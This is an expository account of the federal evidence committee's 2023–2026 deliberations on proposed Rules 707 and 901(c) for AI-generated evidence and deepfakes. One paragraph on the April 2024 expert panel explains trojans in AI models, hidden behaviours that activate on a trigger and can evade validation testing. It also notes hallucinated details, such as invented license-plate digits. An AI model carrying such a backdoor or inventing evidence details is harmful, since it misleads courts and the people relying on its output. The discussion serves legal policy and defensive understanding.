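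Capra had more doubts about the conditions for Rule 901(b)(9). Several of the conditions concerned disclosure, and he could not see why they were necessary to show that evidence was authentic. A DNA report can be genuine even if the prosecutor has withheld the program's earlier runs. He suggested that disclosure duties might belong in the rules of civil or criminal procedure. The conditions would also have been less strict than they looked, because a judge applying the Rule 104(b) standard would ask only whether a jury *could* find that independent testing had taken place. For Rule 902(13), he thought a cross-reference to Rule 901(b)(9) would be enough.

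Capra pointed out that some ways of discrediting a person under Rule 806 make no sense for a machine, which has no criminal record or character for truthfulness. But a machine can produce inconsistent results, and its data can be biased. He thought a rule listing the permitted attacks would be a good idea eventually.

Capra's alternative to amending Rule 702 was a new one-sentence rule, the first draft of Rule 707. Under this draft, when machine output "would be subject to Rule 702 if testified to by a human witness", the judge "must find that the output satisfies the requirements of Rule 702". Capra saw no benefit in restating those requirements, since any difference in wording would raise questions about how the two rules fit together.

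Whether the draft rule applied depended on the kind of conclusion a machine produced, not on its technology, so the committee did not have to define AI. Timothy Lau of the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, warned in April that defining it might be impossible. But the draft addressed only part of Roth's complaint. It would subject machine output to the same *Daubert* hearings that she considered inadequate, and it left impeachment for later.

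### The objections of April 2024

John Bates, the federal judge who chaired the Standing Committee, asked at the April meeting whether Rule 707 would apply to basic scientific instruments that courts already accept. Schiltz said it would, because their results are "machine-generated" too, and he gave blood-alcohol analysis as an example. He feared that whenever an opponent objected, the proponent would have to go through a full *Daubert* analysis, and that a rule this broad would overwhelm trials.

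Roth replied that courts had reviewed the reliability of radar guns for decades and had long accepted them, and that basic machine-generated receipts would easily pass. This is a good answer to the worry that judges would exclude sound evidence, but Schiltz was mainly worried about the time needed to admit it. Even an easy showing takes some work, and a party could demand one for every device in the case. Schiltz noted that judges had first made opponents of social media evidence justify their objections, but the first draft of Rule 707 had no such requirement.

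Another member thought trial judges already had the tools they needed. She described a case in which a city medical examiner refused to give a defendant the source code behind DNA evidence. The judge ordered the office to produce it under a protective order, which restricts how the recipient may use it. When a colleague asked whether this would work with a private vendor, she answered that companies would hand over their code if courts would otherwise refuse to admit their results. Capra suggested that most trial judges do not require source code, and that an amendment might prompt more of them to require it.

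Her case shows that a determined judge can get the code from a government laboratory. It is weaker evidence about private companies, because the threat works only if judges are willing to exclude the results. Roth argued that without an expert witness, the rules gave judges no clear authority to exclude results as unreliable. Capra's reply also has a weakness, since his draft did not mention source code or access of any kind.

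A member had earlier suggested that the most useful protection would be to let opponents test the software. Schiltz said that trade secrets often make this impossible, so a testing requirement could keep out crucial evidence that courts commonly admit, such as DNA results. One member thought exclusion might be appropriate if nobody could test the software.

Someone also asked whether the rule could distinguish everyday systems, such as clocks, from forensic ones, such as facial recognition. Capra promised to bring a narrower version to the fall meeting.

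### The November draft and its exceptions

The next version, in the Advisory Committee's November 2024 agenda book, kept the original sentence almost unchanged but specifically cited Rule 702(a)–(d). Capra presumably did this because the opening words of Rule 702 require a witness "qualified as an expert", which a machine cannot be. But those words also give the proponent the burden of proof and set the more-likely-than-not standard. Because the draft left them out, it stated neither, and judges would again have to look to Rule 104(a) for the standard.

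Some of Roth's conditions reappeared in the draft Committee Note. Judges were to consider whether a program's training data represented the population involved in the case, and whether testers had validated the program in similar circumstances. The note's example was a small quantity of DNA from several people who are probably related. Under an optional paragraph, shown in brackets, courts were also to be wary of software whose developer had declined to make it widely available to independent researchers.

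In Roth's gun case, the prosecution could therefore no longer rely on a certificate alone and would have to convince the judge that the program worked on mixtures like this one. But it could make that showing at a hearing with studies and affidavits, and the jury might still get the result without hearing from anyone who could explain it. Critics later complained that the rule would make it easier to offer AI evidence without a human expert. Roth replied in a 2026 comment letter that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

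Committee member Judge Richard Sullivan raised a harder problem at the November meeting, covered in Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules* (2024). He said the technology seemed to be reaching a point where no witness could explain how a machine learns, and that its results might be reliable but could not go through the traditional *Daubert* analysis. He saw this as a reason to have a rule, but it is also a problem for Rule 707, which relies on Rule 702's requirements. A judge could look at how often the program gets the right answer in tests without asking how it works, but the draft did not say whether that would be enough.

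Capra responded to Schiltz by adding a final sentence that exempted "basic scientific instruments or routinely relied upon commercial software". The draft note explained that the exemption would let judges avoid needless litigation over output that people regularly rely on in commerce outside the courtroom. Its examples were a mercury thermometer, a battery-operated digital thermometer and a spreadsheet that averages data.

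Those examples are easy, but the wording is much less clear about the devices the committee had discussed. Schiltz had treated blood-alcohol analysis as basic, but the draft note opens with software-driven blood-alcohol results as an example of the evidence that made the rule necessary. A judge deciding whether Roth's breath-test printout was exempt could cite either view.

"Routinely relied upon" also leaves open who must do the relying and for what purpose. STRmix is a commercial product, and a crime laboratory might use it every day. The draft note's reference to commerce outside litigation suggests that such use would not count, but the rule's text contains no such limit. Roth had also listed Fitbit data offered to show whether someone was asleep at a particular time. Many people rely on a Fitbit, but usually not to establish the exact minute they woke up. The draft note warned about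 using a process for purposes its makers did not intend, and a broad reading of the exception would let in evidence from such uses without a reliability test.

The note also limited its examples to cases with no "evidence of untrustworthiness", but the rule exempted the listed instruments and software without qualification. An opponent who could show that a digital thermometer was faulty would have support in the note but not in the rule's text, and the committee had heard in October 2023 that many lawyers read only the text.

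The committee later dropped the software exception. A June 2025 version, which Bexis (2025) reproduced on the Drug and Device Law blog, exempted only "basic scientific instruments". That removed the argument for exempting STRmix as commercial software, but it did not settle whether a breath tester counts as a basic scientific instrument.

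## The April 2024 expert panel and the decisions that followed

On the morning of April 19, 2024, eight experts spoke to the committee in Washington about AI and its use as evidence. Capra had assembled the panel with help from Timothy Lau of the Federal Judicial Center. Schiltz introduced the session by telling members that the Judicial Conference was discussing AI's effect on the federal courts, and that Chief Justice John Roberts had launched an initiative to help courts adapt to it. That afternoon, the committee discussed the first drafts of both rules.

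In a memo in the April 2024 agenda book of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, Capra listed three goals for the panel: to explain how machines generate information that parties could use at trial and why it might be inaccurate, how parties might offer it in court, and how to combat deepfakes. The first six speakers concentrated on the technology, and the last two, Roth and Wexler, discussed the rules.

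### What the technical experts said

Michael Majurski, Alden Dima and Timothy Blattner, computer scientists at NIST, spoke first. They described the development of AI and of deep learning, in which a program learns patterns from examples instead of following human-written rules. According to the minutes of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, they discussed the many technologies that now track, transcribe, alter and generate information. They warned about deepfakes and about hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. They also stressed the need for ways to assess these risks and to make AI systems reliable and explainable, work they said was still under way.

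The three also covered security. All of them had worked on TrojAI, a government project to detect trojans in AI models. A trojan is a hidden behavior that someone plants in a model, which works normally until its input contains a particular trigger. Such a model could do well in a validation study, because the test cases are unlikely to include the trigger. The minutes give no example of this from a trial, but the risk is a reason for courts to ask who had access to a model as well as how it scored.

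The next speakers were Peter Henderson, a Princeton computer scientist with a law degree; Bruce Hedin, a consultant who measures how well AI performs legal tasks; and Claire Leibowicz, who ran the media program at the Partnership on AI, an organization that works with technology companies, news outlets and civil society groups. According to the minutes, which summarize their talks together, they explained that AI makes mistakes because it fills in content and makes predictions even when it lacks the necessary information. It may mistranslate a foreign language, invent source material, or add false details to a blurry image. If someone uses it to sharpen a picture of a license plate, it may produce a legible number that is only a guess.

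The group told the committee that assessing a system's reliability requires access to all its inputs and outputs, and that trade-secret protection often prevents that access. The outputs matter because a party could enhance the license plate ten times and offer only the version that helps its case. The speakers also wanted lawyers to learn more about using the technology reliably. They emphasized four things Hedin looks for in his own work: evidence that the technology is effective, competent operators, people accountable for its use, and a transparent process.

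The group said deepfakes were rapidly becoming better, more numerous and easier to produce. They considered false claims that genuine material is fake as great a threat to the courts as deepfakes themselves. They had limited hopes for detection and described ways of marking media at creation so that its origin can be checked later. Developers and creators would have to cooperate for such markers to become widespread.

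Grossman had argued earlier that criminals would avoid watermarks. This is a strong objection to labels on fakes, but a weaker one to markers on genuine recordings, because honest owners have good reason to keep them. However, until most devices add a marker, its absence proves very little. This had not changed much by October 2026, when the committee heard from another panel. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* that Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, told the members that each company still had its own watermarking system, so there was no universal way to verify content. She also doubted that there would ever be a scientific method for detecting AI images.

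### Two problems, and what fitted neither

In the afternoon discussion, one member pointed out that Rule 901 governs authenticity, whereas machine output also raises a separate question of reliability, which he thought belonged in a provision like draft Rule 707. Schiltz agreed that requiring a showing of reliability to prove authenticity mixed "apples and oranges". This was an objection to Grimm and Grossman's revision of Rule 901(b)(9), and Capra said his instinct was to leave reliability out of that rule.

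Rule 901(b)(9) already mixed the two, however, because it asks for an "accurate result". Capra thought the accuracy requirement probably belonged in a rule like 707 but would be hard to remove now. John Bates, the Standing Committee's chair, doubted that the committee could leave Rule 901(b)(9) unchanged if it wrote a new rule on machine output. Capra eventually decided to explain the relationship between the rules in a Committee Note. According to the 2026 draft, output that passes the reliability test of Rule 702 or 707 automatically satisfies Rule 901(b)(9), but satisfying Rule 901(b)(9) is not enough to admit it.

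Another speaker distinguished analytical from generative AI. He said that courts routinely admit DNA analysis, which relies on algorithms that people consider AI, but that generative AI, and deepfakes in particular, were new to the courts. The minutes attribute these remarks to "Peter Hedin", a combination of two panelists' names. The speaker was probably Bruce Hedin, though it could have been Peter Henderson.

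By the end of 2024 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules had settled on its two problems, and its May 2025 agenda described them the same way. Grossman and Grimm (2025), in *Judicial Approaches to Acknowledged and Unacknowledged AI-Generated Evidence*, divided the subject by whether the parties agree that AI produced the evidence. Either division groups most evidence the same way. A DNA program is analytical, everyone knows that the laboratory used it, and the dispute is over its reliability. With a cloned voice, the software is generative, the proponent denies that anyone used it, and the dispute is over authenticity.

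The sharpened license plate is harder to classify. The software is generative, but the proponent admits using it and the opponent's complaint is that the number may be wrong, so calling the picture a deepfake would be misleading. It would come under Rule 707 only if a judge thought a human who supplied the missing digits would be giving an expert opinion. The committee's description later moved toward Grossman and Grimm's, when Furman's May 2026 report to the Standing Committee called machine output "acknowledged" AI.

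Wexler's objection that the rules should not single out AI also came up again in May 2026, when James Dever, who had succeeded Bates, asked why the stricter test for deepfakes should not apply to all alleged forgeries. Jesse Furman, Schiltz's successor, suggested that a broader rule would save the committee from defining generative AI. Capra was reluctant because a broader rule would change settled law on other evidence, such as social media posts.

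In April 2024, Lau warned that AI might be impossible to define. Capra agreed and suggested a more flexible word, such as "synthetic". Two years later he used "artificial intelligence" because many people had complained that "machine-generated" covered too much. He took the definition in the 2026 draft of Rule 707 from a federal statute. The definition covers machine-based systems that make "predictions, recommendations or decisions" for objectives set by humans. This arguably includes a spreadsheet that forecasts next year's sales, which supports Lau's concern about defining AI.

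Disclosure was the largest unresolved subject. The technical experts had emphasized access to AI systems, and Roth told the members that audits by an independent body such as NIST would reduce the need for opponents to inspect the software themselves. In November 2024 the committee decided that disclosure requirements fit better in the rules of civil or criminal procedure, and agreed to raise the matter with the committees responsible for them. This makes sense, since those rules already govern what the parties must give each other before trial. But unless another committee acted, a judge applying Rule 707 could have to assess software that the opponent had never been able to examine.

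### The argument over waiting

The members who feared that a rule on AI would soon be obsolete also thought that a rule general enough to last might add little to the Rules of Evidence, which were already general and flexible.

In April 2024 one member said he would like to see how judges handled AI evidence before proposing anything. There were very few cases, and the committee might need more data to judge how serious the problem was. Capra agreed that there were few cases but suggested getting ahead of an expected "onslaught". He also acknowledged that waiting had worked with social media.

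The lack of cases may mean that fakes are rare in federal court, or that nobody notices them. The best figures come from a January 2026 Federal Judicial Center survey, which asked every federal trial judge, including magistrate and bankruptcy judges, about challenges to alleged deepfakes. Of the 931 who replied (a 45 percent response rate), only 15 had encountered such a challenge. That supports the members who wanted to wait. Elizabeth Shapiro, the Justice Department's representative, argued that the few judges who had faced the issue were managing without a special rule.

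But the survey could include only the fakes that someone challenged. One judge mentioned a case that Brinsa traced to a federal court in Texas. A confidential informant had given the government fabricated audiovisual evidence that led to another person's indictment. The government later dropped the case, and the fabrication came out in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established that the informant used AI, but the case shows that fabricated evidence can do serious harm without producing a ruling on authenticity.

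Some evidence also suggested that the existing rules might not be enough. Capra told the committee in May 2026 about a federal court in Virginia that had accepted a witness's testimony as sufficient to authenticate a video, despite a credible claim that it was a deepfake. Rule 901 is supposed to work that way, but the result would have been different under draft Rule 901(c). The case weakens the argument that judges can simply demand more proof when they have doubts, though it doesn't show that the video was fake.

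Critics outside the committee were impatient. Losey (2024), in *WARNING*, accused the members of treating deepfakes as a "fake problem" and thinking Grimm and Grossman were wrong. Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews* quotes Rebecca Delfino as saying that judges would get no new tools from the judiciary for at least three to five years. She also complained that the committee had dismissed her proposal "out of hand". Her complaint was somewhat unfair, because Capra's November 2024 draft had adopted part of the proposal for recordings that an opponent had given some reason to doubt.

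Grimm, who had been arguing since 2023 that AI required a new rule, attended the November 2024 meeting remotely. In their 2025 article, Grossman and Grimm wrote that even computer scientists now found it nearly impossible to tell fake content from real. If that is right, counting court cases measures the problem poorly, because the most convincing fakes will go undetected and never be counted.

The same point is a problem for the proposed rule. Shapiro asked in May 2026 how an opponent could make the initial showing if deepfakes were undetectable. Capra admitted the difficulty but said that other signs could be enough, such as the device where someone found the file or the material stored alongside it. Like Grimm, he expected judges to improve with experience. His answer is reasonable for a file with a traceable history, but it helps less when someone receives a recording without one.

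### The decisions of November 2024

Furman, a federal trial judge in Manhattan, chaired his first meeting on November 8, 2024, at New York University's law school. According to his December 2024 report to the Standing Committee, the members tentatively agreed on draft Rule 707 and planned to consider it again in the spring, with the aim of publishing it for comment. They thought it better to wait and see how courts handled deepfakes, since the existing rules might well be flexible enough, but they wanted to agree on the wording of Rule 901(c) so that they could respond if problems arose.

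The members had little evidence that either problem was common in federal trials. The committee probably treated the two drafts differently because Rule 901 already gives judges a test, though a lenient one, for a suspicious recording, while no reliability test clearly applies to output offered without an expert. The report also raised the concern that machine learning errors could be buried in a program and hard to find.

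In his report, Furman was more cautious than Capra, whose draft note had called the higher standard of proof for deepfakes justified. Furman wrote that the standard could be justified if deepfakes became common and extremely difficult to detect. The committee had therefore identified what would persuade it to act, but not how many cases would be enough.

Having a draft ready would save only some time, because public comment and the later approvals would still have to follow. Furman told the members in May 2026 that even if they published Rule 901(c) that summer, it would not take effect until December 1, 2028.

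### The drafts in 2025 and 2026

On May 2, 2025, the committee approved Rule 707 for public comment. It decided against publishing Rule 901(c) but kept it on the agenda for the fall, according to UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)*. In June, the Standing Committee agreed to publish Rule 707, and the comment period ran from August until February 16, 2026. Of the 59 written comments, only 3 supported the rule without reservation, while 27 wanted changes and 27 opposed it. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association thought the problem was already real, especially in criminal cases. Others called the rule premature. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) argued that the rule would encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. In a statement in the January hearing packet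 of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), one witness urged the committee to write standards for machines instead of borrowing those for human experts.

The committee kept the Rule 702 standards but considered three new versions of Rule 707 on May 7, 2026. The members preferred one that would ordinarily require an expert to show the judge that the AI was reliable, unless other proof, such as convincing validation studies, was enough. It also required notice before trial and replaced the exemption for scientific instruments with one for facts that courts accept without proof, such as distances on Google Maps. Judge Sullivan had raised the problem of systems that nobody can explain. Under the draft note, judges should usually exclude the results of such systems unless an expert describes the training and shows a low error rate. Shapiro said that the Justice Department would rather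 have no Rule 707, because parties were not yet offering AI evidence without experts. Nicole Owens, a federal defender from Idaho, replied that her colleagues were already seeing such evidence. She distinguished a plain copy of a phone's contents, which might need no expert, from an AI tool's conclusions about the relationships between the people in it.

The members were also divided over whether to publish Rule 901(c), so they put off both drafts until the fall, when they could hear from technical experts and trial lawyers. Brinsa reports that before that meeting, Capra proposed adding to the note a list of facts that could support a deepfake challenge, including missing metadata, inconsistent timestamps and independent evidence that contradicts the recording, which would help Bill, who has five witnesses but no proof that AI made the voicemail. The committee had approved neither redraft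 when it met in Boston on October 15, 2026. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Even if the committee goes ahead, neither rule is likely to take effect before December 2029 because of the missed year.
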